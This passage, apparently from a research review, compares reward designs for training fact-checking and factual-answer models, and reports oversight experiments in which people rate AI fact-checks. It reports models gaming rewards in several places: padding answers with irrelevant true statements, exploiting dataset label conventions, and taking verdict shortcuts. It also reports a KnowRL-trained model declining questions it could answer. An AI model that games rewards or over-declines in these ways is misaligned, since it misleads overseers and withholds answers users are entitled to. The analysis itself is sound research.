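| Plain reinforcement learning | 71.6% | 73.6% | 52.5% | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| With label weights | 74.0% | 86.3% | 58.8% | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| With tool bonus | 70.6% | 85.7% | 60.0% | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| With both | 75.4% | 86.9% | 65.6% | 6.7 | 2.4 |

The plain version improved on the datasets it was trained on but scored ten points lower on ClaimPlus, which suggests that it learned narrowly. Adding both the weights and the bonus more than reversed the drop. However, each row comes from a single training run, and ten points on ClaimPlus is only 16 claims, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

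As the last column shows, with the tool bonus alone the model opened a page for roughly every second claim and otherwise relied on search snippets. A likely reason is that searches and visits draw on the same budget, but a search can carry three queries while a visit opens only one page. Even the final version opened only 2.4 pages per claim, while Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers visited six sites. Relying on snippets differs from click restraint because fact-checkers do open the page they choose.

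The model's searching did improve in some ways. After fine-tuning, 8.3% of its queries on QuanTemp++ repeated an earlier query word for word. After reinforcement learning, only 0.2% did, and its search results overlapped slightly less with what it had already found.

### Verification or labelling conventions

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets could exist because the new claims are harder. It could also exist because the model learned how each dataset's annotators use the labels, which helps only on a test from the same dataset. The scores for the two inconclusive labels help to distinguish these explanations, because the use of these labels varies most between datasets. The table gives F1 before and after reinforcement learning.

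| Dataset | "Conflicting", before | "Conflicting", after | "Not enough information", before | "Not enough information", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuanTemp++ | 33.2 | 75.9 | – | – |
| AVeriTeC | 25.7 | 26.4 | 10.8 | 19.1 |
| ClaimPlus (new) | 34.3 | 29.1 | 34.5 | 66.8 |
| Climate-FEVER (new) | 15.3 | 16.2 | 17.1 | 10.7 |
| HealthFC (new) | – | – | 39.0 | 53.8 |

The trained model became much better at identifying "conflicting" claims in QuanTemp++, which supplied 1,523 of its 1,717 training examples with that label, but barely improved on them in other datasets. If it had learned to recognise conflicting evidence in general, it should have improved wherever the label exists. In QuanTemp++, "conflicting" typically means that a claim is partly true and partly false. In ClaimPlus, it stands in for "misleading", which can describe a claim whose every figure is correct. Neither use matches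 the definition in the model's instructions, that credible sources materially disagree. GPT-5.4 had no chance to learn these conventions, and on ClaimPlus it found only 15% of the "misleading" claims while getting most of the true and false ones right.

SciFact allows a simpler shortcut. Wang and colleagues reasonably removed its inconclusive claims, because SciFact's "no information" label means only that its own collection of abstracts lacks evidence on the claim. But this left every scientific claim in training either supported or refuted. A model can therefore gain points on the test by learning to always give a verdict on claims that sound scientific, which is a bad habit in real use.

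The scores for the "not enough information" label are the best evidence that the model learned something general. All of the label's training examples came from AVeriTeC, yet its score nearly doubled on ClaimPlus and rose by 15 points on HealthFC. Learning AVeriTeC's conventions doesn't obviously explain those gains. The model seems to have learned when to stop without a verdict, although the fall on Climate-FEVER shows that this doesn't carry over to every dataset.

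OpenFC probably learned some of both, and labelling conventions probably account for much of its lead over GPT-5.4. An easy test would be to run the trained model with its search tools switched off. If it still did well on QuanTemp++ and poorly on ClaimPlus, much of its performance would be coming from the wording of the claims. V and colleagues' result for a model given only the wording makes this plausible.

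### Paying for the right evidence

An obvious remedy is to withhold the reward for a right verdict unless the evidence is right too. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, did this with models of 3 billion parameters. They trained on two datasets in which annotators had marked the passages that settle each claim, and their reward has three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{label}} \times w_{\text{validity}} + R_{\text{evidence}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

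The right label is worth 2 points and the right format 1. The evidence score measures the overlap between the passages the model cites and the marked ones. It is the number of passages in both lists divided by the number in either. Unusually, the design also includes a validity weight, which ties the label points to the evidence. For a "support" or "refute" verdict, the model gets the full 2 points only if it cites every marked passage. It gets 1 point if it cites more than half of them, and otherwise none.

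Suppose that three passages settle a claim, and the model gives the right verdict but cites two of them and one irrelevant passage. The correct and cited lists contain four different passages in total and share two, so the evidence score is 0.5. The validity weight is also 0.5, and the total is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 out of a possible 4. A correct verdict with no correct evidence scores 1, less than the 2 given for a wrong verdict with perfect evidence. OpenFC's reward ranks these two outcomes in the opposite order.

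Most of the improvement was in finding the right evidence, which verdict accuracy doesn't measure. On FEVER, which was not used in training, the trained Qwen model's verdict accuracy rose from 62.8% to 69.6%. Joint accuracy, the share of claims with both the right verdict and exactly the right evidence, rose from 19.0% to 49.1%, above GPT-4o's 41.1%.

However, a third measure accepts answers that cite all the marked passages even if they also cite some unnecessary ones, and on it the score rose only from 47.2% to 55.9%. The untrained model was therefore often finding the right passages already but citing unnecessary ones too, and training mainly taught it to cite less. This helps anyone who has to check the citations, but it is a smaller achievement than learning to find evidence.

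The SciFact results also need careful interpretation. Joint accuracy rose from 22.8% to 38.8%, but the latter figure averages 90.3% on "not enough information" claims, 11.4% on supported claims and 14.8% on refuted ones. The model doesn't need complete evidence to be marked correct on "not enough information" claims. The reward also exempts these claims from the validity weight, so "not enough information" is the only verdict that can still earn the full 2 points as a guess.

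He and colleagues also trained without the validity weight, and after about 60 steps the Qwen model began to cite far fewer of the marked passages, even though the reward still included the separate evidence score. It had apparently learned a shortcut, such as answering "support" after confirming one part of a claim. Making the reward for the verdict depend on the evidence worked better than rewarding the two separately.

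The method requires annotators to mark the right passages in advance. Veri-R1 searches a fixed collection, assumed to be reliable, at most three times per claim. The researchers kept only claims on which GPT-4o had matched both the label and the evidence exactly. On the open web, many pages could settle the Norland claim, and a reward based on the annotators' list would penalize a model for finding a better source.

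### Searching for the other side

A model that looks only for confirming evidence will often find some. *ToE* (Tree of Evidence; Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the search for counter-evidence a separate action. When the evidence on a whole claim is too weak, the system splits the claim into parts and then combines the results. At each step it chooses among eight actions: search for counter-evidence, search one of six sources (the general web, academic papers, Wikipedia, social media, fact-checking sites or Reddit), or stop.

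A tiny network makes this choice from 29 numbers that describe the claim and the search so far. The language model that writes the queries and reads the documents gets no training, so ToE learns where to look but not how to read. After each search, another network estimates how likely the claim is to be true (veracity) and how well the evidence supports that estimate (reliability), both from 0 to 1. The reward is roughly:

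$$r = \Delta_{\text{reliability}} + 0.5 \times |\Delta_{\text{veracity}}| + \text{bonuses} - 0.01$$

The bonuses include 0.1 for an official or authoritative source and a small amount for each new item of evidence. If a search for evidence against the Norland claim found the statistics office's figures, reliability might rise from 0.4 to 0.7 and veracity might fall from 0.6 to 0.2. The reward would be 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.59, before the bonus for new evidence.

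ToE partly rewards the choice of source, but a language model decides what counts as authoritative, and a name like "Norland Economic Institute" is designed to pass that kind of test. The reward also doesn't depend on the reference verdict. The searcher gets it for moving another network's estimates in either direction, and a persuasive falsehood can do that as well as a good source.

In a test on 30 claims, ToE was right on 80.0% with all its actions and on 63.3% without the counter-evidence search. Accuracy on false claims fell from 75% to 50%. This is consistent with the search helping to expose falsehoods, but the overall difference is only five claims, three of them false. Removing the fact-checking sites and Wikipedia reduced accuracy more, to 56.6%. ToE can read PolitiFact and Snopes, so some of its success comes from finding someone else's verdict.

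Wang, Zhang and colleagues report larger tests against seven other methods, most of which do no searching. ToE came first on all four datasets with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the language model, and on two with a smaller OpenAI model. Its biggest margin, 64% against 40%, was on a set of deliberately deceptive claims that were all false, so a program that called everything false would have scored 100%.

### Rewards for independent sources

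The closest thing to a reward for triangulation appeared in October 2026. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) began with 256 answers that had passed a correctness check, all from Yuanbao, a search assistant run by the Chinese company Tencent. In 85 of them (33.2%), the cited sources were not independent of one another.

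Their reward comes from a small model trained to put six questions to an answer. It asks whether the main claim has a relevant citation, whether at least two cited sources support it, and whether those go back to different origins. It then asks whether the answer noticed any disagreement among the sources, whether it represented the agreement or disagreement fairly, and, if sources conflict, whether it weighed their authority and date. The score is the number of the first question the answer fails, or 7 if it fails none, and the reward is

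$$\frac{\text{score} - 1}{6}$$

An answer about Norland fails the question about origins if it cites three newspapers that all relied on one press release. It scores 3 and earns a third of a point, and citing more such newspapers doesn't raise the score. An answer could earn the full point if it compares the institute's figure with the statistics office's, identifies the source of each, and explains why the office is the better source.

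Training Qwen3-8B on this reward raised its average score on 512 questions from 2.83 to 4.19, as judged by a different model. Much of the gain came from the easiest requirement, a proper citation. The number of answers without one fell from 186 to 20. Among answers that cited at least two supporting sources, the share whose sources were independent rose from 57% to 65%. This is progress on the habit that models lack, but the improvement is much smaller than the average score suggests.

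Zhao and colleagues gave the model a fixed set of documents for each question, so it learned to use sources better but not to search for independent ones. If every document repeats the press release, no honest answer can score above 3, whereas a fact-checker would keep searching. The reward also does not depend on whether the answer is true, so it would have to be combined with a reward for the verdict.

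Other recent rewards are related to source choice but don't directly reward it. *STAMP* (2026) credits the search step that first found evidence the answer later cites, because a single reward at the end can't distinguish a useful search from a wasted one. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) scores answers partly on whether their citations support them and connect to one another. In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use "source-aware" to describe a reward that considers whether a model got its information from memory or from a search. The model must declare which it used, and it earns points if the answer matches that source. In their tests, a 3-billion-parameter model made up evidence in 16.0% of cases after training with a common method, compared with about 4% with theirs. However, the model can still rely on a lobbyist's website as long as it declares that it used a search.

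Rewarding a model for how it treats sources has also worked poorly. Su and colleagues, who swapped trust labels on pieces of evidence to see whether verdicts changed, added rewards for adjusting confidence and searching to match the labels, but the model's verdicts became no steadier. Training on each claim twice, with the labels swapped the second time but the correct verdict unchanged, reduced the share of confident verdicts that changed from 8.9% to 7.8% in a 4-billion-parameter model and had no detectable effect in a larger one. The swap changed 20.3% of Veri-R1's confident verdicts, more than for any other model in the main test, although Veri-R1 was tested with an unfamiliar prompt. It had trained only on a collection where every source was trustworthy, so it had no chance to learn what a trust label should mean.

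No published work from 2026 appears to reward lateral reading itself. Such a reward would be hard to design well. A bonus for searching a publisher's name would be easy to program, but a model could earn it with a pointless search. A better reward would check whether the model had found the right facts about the publisher, as DRAGUN's assessors do. That would require thousands of rubrics like theirs, or an automatic judge that the model couldn't learn to fool during training.

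### The same habits in writing

Training takes a lot of computing power (the last stage of OpenFC alone occupied eight high-end graphics cards for four and a half days), but a developer can instead write the missing habits down as instructions for the model. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) turns the guidelines published by the news agency AFP's fact-checking service into a set of instruction files. Separate files cover splitting a claim, judging a source's credibility and cross-checking, and the cross-checking file includes how to tell whether sources are independent. At each step the model picks the files it needs.

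On AVeriTeC, the guideline files raised accuracy from 70.8% to 74.8% for GPT-4o and from 73.9% to 76.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model. OpenFC scored a similar 75.4% on nearly the same claims, but it searched the open web, while the other models searched a fixed collection that was sure to contain useful evidence. The gains were also uneven, and one Qwen model's gain of 2.2 points was too small to rule out chance.

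Most of the benefit came from using the guidelines during the search rather than when deciding the verdict. Chen, He and Li say one result was more precise queries, which alone could raise accuracy even if the model never looked into a publisher. Removing the credibility and cross-checking files one at a time would show whether those habits help. They might not on AVeriTeC, where few of the reference questions concern the source.

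## Training a model's own answers with fact-checking rewards

OpenFC and similar verifiers learn to judge claims made by others. Chatbots mostly make their own claims, so other researchers train a model on its ordinary answers. The model answers a question, an automatic checker grades the answer, and training makes answers with good grades more likely. The checker is used only during training, and the model never has to check an answer itself.

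Most of these checkers split an answer into statements and check each one, as SAFE does. One of them, VeriScore, searches Google for evidence. Its original version took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training that needs thousands of grades. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut this to under five seconds by running many steps at once.

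### Choosing among a model's own answers

Training a model on accurate text can make it less accurate. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write biographies. When the model could look things up, 55.4% of its facts were correct, compared with 39.1% from memory. After fine-tuning on the looked-up biographies, 35.7% of its facts were correct, slightly fewer than the 37.9% after fine-tuning on biographies it had written from memory. Training it to prefer the looked-up biographies to its own reduced the figure to 23.5%. Lin and colleagues think the model learned to supply the kind of detail it didn't know.

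FLAME therefore trains on the model's own answers to factual questions. The model writes several answers, and the checker calculates the share of facts in each that are correct. The best and worst answers form a pair, and preference training teaches the model to favor the better one. Other pairs teach it to follow the user's instructions. In a 70-billion-parameter model, FLAME raised the share of correct facts in biographies from 42.3% with standard training to 47.9%. Wrong facts fell from 35.0 to 28.5 per biography, while correct ones rose slightly.

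*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) labels each answer and each sentence as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. A sentence is good only if evidence supports every statement in it. An answer is good if it scores above a threshold on a measure that combines precision with the number of statements, up to a target of 100. Training on this score mostly made answers longer. A small Gemma model went from 66.8 to 135.1 statements per answer, while its precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. Its combined score rose from 61.7 to 86.5.

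### Grading new answers throughout training

Reinforcement learning grades fresh answers as the model changes. The method that Chen and colleagues developed, which later work calls FactGRPO, uses this reward:

$$R = \frac{S}{1 + T} + \lambda \log(1 + S) + \mu w$$

Here $T$ is the number of statements in the answer and $S$ is the number that evidence supports. The last term rewards relevance and general quality. In it, $w$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. Answers in the wrong format get a reward of −1. The main version sets $\lambda$ to 0 and $\mu$ to 0.1. It raised the precision of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 45.0% to 68.1% and the number of supported statements per answer from 23.5 to 29.0, averaged over six test sets.

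KnowRL, by Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, is meant to teach reasoning models to admit ignorance. A right answer earns 2 points, declining to answer earns 1, and a wrong answer costs 1. The model also earns points for using the right format and for the share of facts in its reasoning that a knowledge base supports. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, and the other points are equal, attempting an answer earns on average

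$$2p - (1 - p) = 3p - 1$$

This is more than the 1 point for declining only if $p$ is above two thirds, so a model that is 60% sure of an answer scores higher on average by declining.

In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) also train on short questions with known answers. They sample six answers to each question and record whether any was right and whether all six meant the same thing. Based on this, they state in the prompt whether the model seems to know the answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer, plus a value between −2 and 2 that depends on the recorded result. As published, that value is the same for every answer to a question, so it cannot by itself widen the gap between right and wrong answers. Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 73.8% on questions the model seemed to know. A further step looks up Wikipedia passages and revises the answer.

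### Padding an answer with true statements

The 1 in FactGRPO's denominator prevents division by zero when an answer contains no statements, but it also favours longer answers at the same precision. At 80% precision, an answer with 8 correct statements out of 10 scores 8/11, or 0.73, while one with 24 out of 30 scores 24/31, or 0.77. This small bonus for detail may be acceptable, since plain precision favours short answers. The larger problem is that $S$ includes every true statement, whether or not it answers the question.

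In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya and colleagues describe a model trained with this method that was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named a few famous ones. This answer earned 0.93 for factuality. An answer with ten statements about Suarez, eight of them correct, would have earned 0.73, plus at most 0.1 for relevance. A plain "I don't know" contains no statements, so it would have earned at most 0.1.

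That model was trained without the relevance term, but Chen and colleagues had seen the same behaviour in their early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model said he was an immigration lawyer and then recited facts about immigration law. The team then compared several versions of the reward. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

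| Reward | Precision | Supported statements | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward that produced the best factual scores also produced the least preferred answers. A relevance bonus of just 0.1 brought the average preference back above 50%. The model could still be padding its answers on obscure subjects, where it has little else to write, without this showing in the average.

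Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant statements in 36% of the biographies from their FactGRPO model. This doesn't show that the reward caused them, because the figure was between 36% and 46% for every method that gave long answers. The untrained model averaged about 1.4 such statements per biography, slightly more than FactGRPO's 1.1.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes an all-or-nothing reward that penalises an answer for any factual inconsistency. Padding an answer therefore earns no extra reward, and each added statement risks a penalty. If each statement independently has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with 10 statements passes 82% of the time and one with 30 passes 55% of the time, so the reward favours short answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counters this by also rewarding the model for including verified facts that it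 knew before training.

### Five methods on one model

Each of the five methods used its own base model, test questions and scoring, so nobody could compare the published gains. Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in its original setting as closely as they could, but none reproduced in full.

FLAME raised accuracy on biographies by 2.6 points over standard training, about half the published gain. A judge preferred its answers only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. These results contradict the claim that FLAME improves accuracy without making answers less helpful. The trained model that Huang and Chen released scored 2.7 points higher than its base model on their combined score. Retraining a model with FactAlign, but without the general-purpose data that Huang and Chen mixed in, lowered the score by 2.6 points.

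The released KnowRL model reproduced the published accuracy gain, but the result is misleading because accuracy was measured only on the questions the model answered. On 500 short questions, accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, slightly more than the published gain. Over the same questions, the share the model declined rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and the number of right answers fell from nine to two.

Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and compared them on four test sets. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA require short answers, the third set asks for biographies, and the fourth contains general factual instructions. The table omits the fourth set because no method did significantly better on it than the untrained model. The final column combines precision with the number of supported statements, counting only relevant statements.

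| Method | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: declined | TruthfulQA: right | Biographies: precision | Biographies: combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 0.342 |
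| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 0.036 |

No method significantly beat the untrained model overall, and the only two significant gains were on biographies. FactGRPO's combined score rose from 0.325 to 0.342, but this gain is not significant if the target number of statements is 23 instead of 20. FAITH's precision was significantly higher when irrelevant statements were left out (37.2% against 28.3%), but its biographies averaged three words and 0.4 supported statements. FactGRPO also lost about 18 points on TruthfulQA, and FAITH lost about 25.

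These losses were already present after the initial fine-tuning, before the models received any reward. FAITH's fine-tuning on short quiz answers cut the average biography from 274 words to three. The reward training that followed changed no method's accuracy on the short-answer tests by more than 0.7 percentage points. The comparison is therefore good evidence that these recipes don't work with limited training, but weak evidence about what the rewards would do with full training.

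Amatya and colleagues had a small budget, so they trained only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to an otherwise unchanged model. They trained each method once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number. FLAME's fine-tuning used answers from an older 70-billion-parameter model and from people, even though the method depends on a model learning from its own answers. The FAITH results leave out the final Wikipedia step because the data was not available in time. Amatya and colleagues had written to all five papers' authors about such discrepancies. By the time of publication, only FAITH's authors had replied, supplying the missing data and confirming that one configuration file was lost.

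The measurements are also fragile. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for every method that gave long answers, far more than the differences between most of the methods. In their audit of 300 statements, the two human annotators agreed with each other on 78%, and VeriScore matched them on 84% of those (a kappa of 0.65). A training reward based on VeriScore therefore contains a good deal of error.

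### Graders at the laboratories

AI companies use similar graders to measure their own models. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares the error rates of GPT-5 and earlier models on the kind of questions people ask ChatGPT.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
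| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The last column shows the drop in correct claims that accompanied the lower error rates. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made 6% fewer correct claims per response than o3, but its share of incorrect claims was 65% lower. Removing claims at random would have left that share unchanged. The fast version made 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o. The chart doesn't show what caused the improvements, because the models differ in many ways and a laboratory that measures errors with a grader may not have used that grader as a training reward.

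Error rates have not fallen with every release. According to Aigazine's report on the GPT-5.2 system card, 1.1% of claims were incorrect for the reasoning version of GPT-5, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2. The shares of responses with at least one major error were 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%. OpenAI used a grading model with web access for this test. The GPT-5 figures differ a lot from those in the earlier chart, with fewer incorrect claims but more responses with a major error, so comparisons make sense only within a single test.

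At such low error rates, the grader's own mistakes matter more. If it wrongly rejected one correct claim in 200, it would add about half a percentage point to every model's measured error rate, which is more than half of GPT-5.2's total. Agreement with human checkers on ordinary claims would not show that the grader's flags are reliable, because a grader could agree with people 99% of the time and still be wrong about most of the claims it flags.

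In 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about subjects such as medicine and law, according to AInauten's *OpenAI claims ChatGPT’s new default model hallucinates way less*. The drop could partly reflect shorter answers. Comparing the number of correct claims per response would show how much.

### Checking, caution or brevity

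A model can lower its error rate by looking things up, leaving out what it is unsure of, or just saying less. Suppose a model describes the Norland Economic Institute in ten statements, six of them correct. The table shows how each habit might change that answer.

| What the model learned | Right | Wrong | Precision | $S/(1+T)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 4 | 60% | 0.55 |
| Brevity: it keeps its two safest statements | 2 | 0 | 100% | 0.67 |
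| Caution: it drops three doubtful statements | 6 | 1 | 86% | 0.75 |
| Checking: it looks up and corrects three statements | 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.82 |

Scoring answers by precision, the share of their statements that are correct, ranks the shortest answer first. FactGRPO's formula ranks the answers correctly here, provided that every statement is relevant. The answers differ most clearly in their number of correct statements, which rises only if the model checks its claims.

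By that standard, KnowRL taught caution. Going by the percentages Ren and colleagues published for one model on 300 SimpleQA questions, wrong answers fell from 234 to 173, declined questions rose from 61 to 122, and right answers stayed at five. They conclude that the model learned "a universal verification behavior", partly because wrong answers also became rarer on Chinese questions, but a habit of declining could carry over to Chinese just as well as a habit of verifying. Their other experiments also point to caution. When the reward covered only format and the facts in the model's reasoning, 80.7% of answers were wrong, compared with 74.0% for format alone. When declining lost a point instead of earning one, 78.7% were wrong, about as many as before training. The drop in errors came mostly from the points for declining, and the fact-checking part of the reward did not reduce errors by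 itself.

Caution still helps the user when a model declines a question it would have got wrong, much as a fact-checker helps by answering "not enough information". It becomes a problem when the model also declines questions it could have answered correctly, as the released KnowRL model apparently did when its right answers fell from nine to two.

The released FactAlign model is the best evidence that this training can do more than make a model cautious or brief. Amatya and colleagues tested it on 190 questions. It made about as many statements per answer as its base model (45.2 against 46.0), with 19% fewer unsupported statements and 6% more supported ones. The model had no search tool, so it had probably become better at recalling what it knew or at choosing statements likely to be true.

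The FactGRPO model's reasoning doesn't look much like fact-checking either. Chen and colleagues used another model to label the strategies in that reasoning. The FactGRPO model relied on techniques such as synthesis, summary, definition and comparison, whereas reasoning data from mathematics and programming mostly shows self-verification, exploration, calculation and backtracking.

Researchers could separate these habits by asking the model about events more recent than its training data, with search optional. They would count right, wrong and declined answers separately, and require long answers to contain a fixed number of relevant statements. A model that had learned to check would search before making a claim and give more right answers than before training, but only with the search tool on. A cautious model would decline more often with or without the tool, and one that had learned only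 brevity would lose its advantage when it had to write at length. Researchers could also plant a false statement in the model's draft to see whether it looked up the correct fact or just deleted the statement.

None of the five methods was tested this way. Chen and colleagues suggest giving the model a search engine while it writes long answers, so that it could look up details it is unsure of. The model could then earn the reward by checking those details, which it cannot do from memory alone.

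## Experiments on fact-checking as a way to oversee AI output

Since training has not yet produced models that reliably check their own answers, people still have to judge those answers. Developers also use people's ratings to train and evaluate models. If raters can't tell a true answer from a convincing false one, training will reward convincing false answers. Researchers call work on this problem scalable oversight, or amplified oversight when an AI system helps the rater.

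Fact-checking is a natural way to oversee AI output because checking a statement is often easier than producing it. Few people could write an account of Norland's labour market, but most could check a figure in one against the statistics office's table. Researchers test a checking procedure by giving judges questions they can't easily answer, hiding the right answers, and counting how often the judges end up right.

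### People and an AI rater on the same sentences

The fullest test, from Google DeepMind, is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the reference. Professionals also disagree about such labels, so some of the "errors" below may be mistakes in the reference labels.

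The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, fine-tuned on fact-checks that people had written. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. A sentence counted as accurate only if all its claims were accurate. The researchers ran the model 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of the remaining attempts that gave that verdict.

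The human raters were 475 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Prolific had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. They did their own research online, and each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings.

Jain and colleagues then combined the AI and human verdicts, accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and using the human raters' majority vote for the other 280 sentences.

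| Who decided | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% | – |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people shown evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

(An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote on all the sentences, which is still below the AI.)

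The combination beat the AI alone because people were more accurate on the sentences where the AI was unsure. People got about 200 of those 280 sentences right and the AI got about 169, and the difference of 31 accounts for the 1.6-point gain. The comparison slightly overstates the gain because the researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to score the method. But the combination also beat the AI at a range of other thresholds, and at the same threshold with a later set of human ratings.

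The averages don't show that the method misses errors in sentences where the AI was confident, because no person saw those sentences. These figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in such sentences. Those 125 errors make up roughly three quarters of the ones that remained even in the best version.

### What to show the rater

The result in the last row of the table depends on what the raters saw. Jain and colleagues split raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the AI's check, and one saw two complete checks that argued for opposite verdicts. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure, for the groups with published figures.

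| What raters saw | All 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The above, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| The above, with confidence as well | – | 84% | Clearly worse than unaided |
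| Two opposing checks | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is inferred from the other figures in its row. (The paper also gives the unaided average as 69.3% in one place, but the breakdown fits 67.3%.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts gained about 15 points in accuracy when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. The loss reflects over-reliance, which means following the AI when they would have done better alone. Showing a verdict and a confidence score without the reasoning also caused over-reliance. Showing only a verdict lowered accuracy on the AI's errors by too little to rule out chance. Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, probably because a quotation can be useful even if the AI's conclusion is wrong. They also left raters to do some of the judging themselves. All forms of help made raters slower,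 and those who saw evidence took longer than most.

The advantage of quotations over no help had a p-value of 0.023, but this was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group, and a standard correction for that many comparisons would make it non-significant. In a separate test, the researchers offered raters a bonus for accuracy. Those who saw quotations scored 72.4% and those who worked unaided scored 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus didn't reduce over-reliance.

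Practice may explain much of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. For the higher figure, Jain and colleagues recruited 264 people from a pool that included earlier participants, but compared them with the unaided raters from the first round. By a later round, the accuracy of unaided individuals had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The combined method then scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations. Showing raters everything, including confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, so help that suits beginners can evidently hold back more practiced raters.

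The warning about explanations has better support, because other experiments found the same thing. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers checked claims that other people had written to be deceptive. Their accuracy was 59% unaided, 73% with passages from Wikipedia and 74% with an explanation from ChatGPT. Reading the explanation took 1.01 minutes per claim, compared with 2.53 for the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, accuracy was 35% with its explanation, 54% with the passages and 49% unaided. Showing both was no better than showing the passages alone.

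In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them rely less on wrong answers.

### Readers who receive a verdict

Most people who see an AI fact-check are not trained raters and have no second check to compare it with. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, studied this situation with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines, half of them true. The fact-checks came from ChatGPT 3.5, which is several generations old. It labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Of the 20 true headlines, it labeled only three true and four false, and gave an uncertain verdict on the other 13.

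Discernment here is the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Seeing the AI's fact-checks changed it by −4.5 percentage points (95% interval −10.0 to 0.9), so the average effect could well be zero. But belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. Some readers apparently took "unsure" as mild support, which is a problem for any system that relies on "not enough information" as its safe answer.

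Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18.1 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT had confirmed hardly any true headlines, so the human fact-checks contained more correct answers. The comparison therefore can't show that readers respond better to human authors.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) comes closest to a replication with a current system. In two experiments with a total of 705 Americans, people rated their trust in headlines from 1 to 5, discussed them with a chatbot, and rated them again. The chatbot used GPT-5.1 with web search and had either a left-leaning or a right-leaning persona and set of news sources. It was correct on 80% to 91% of the headlines, depending on the version and the type of headline.

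| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
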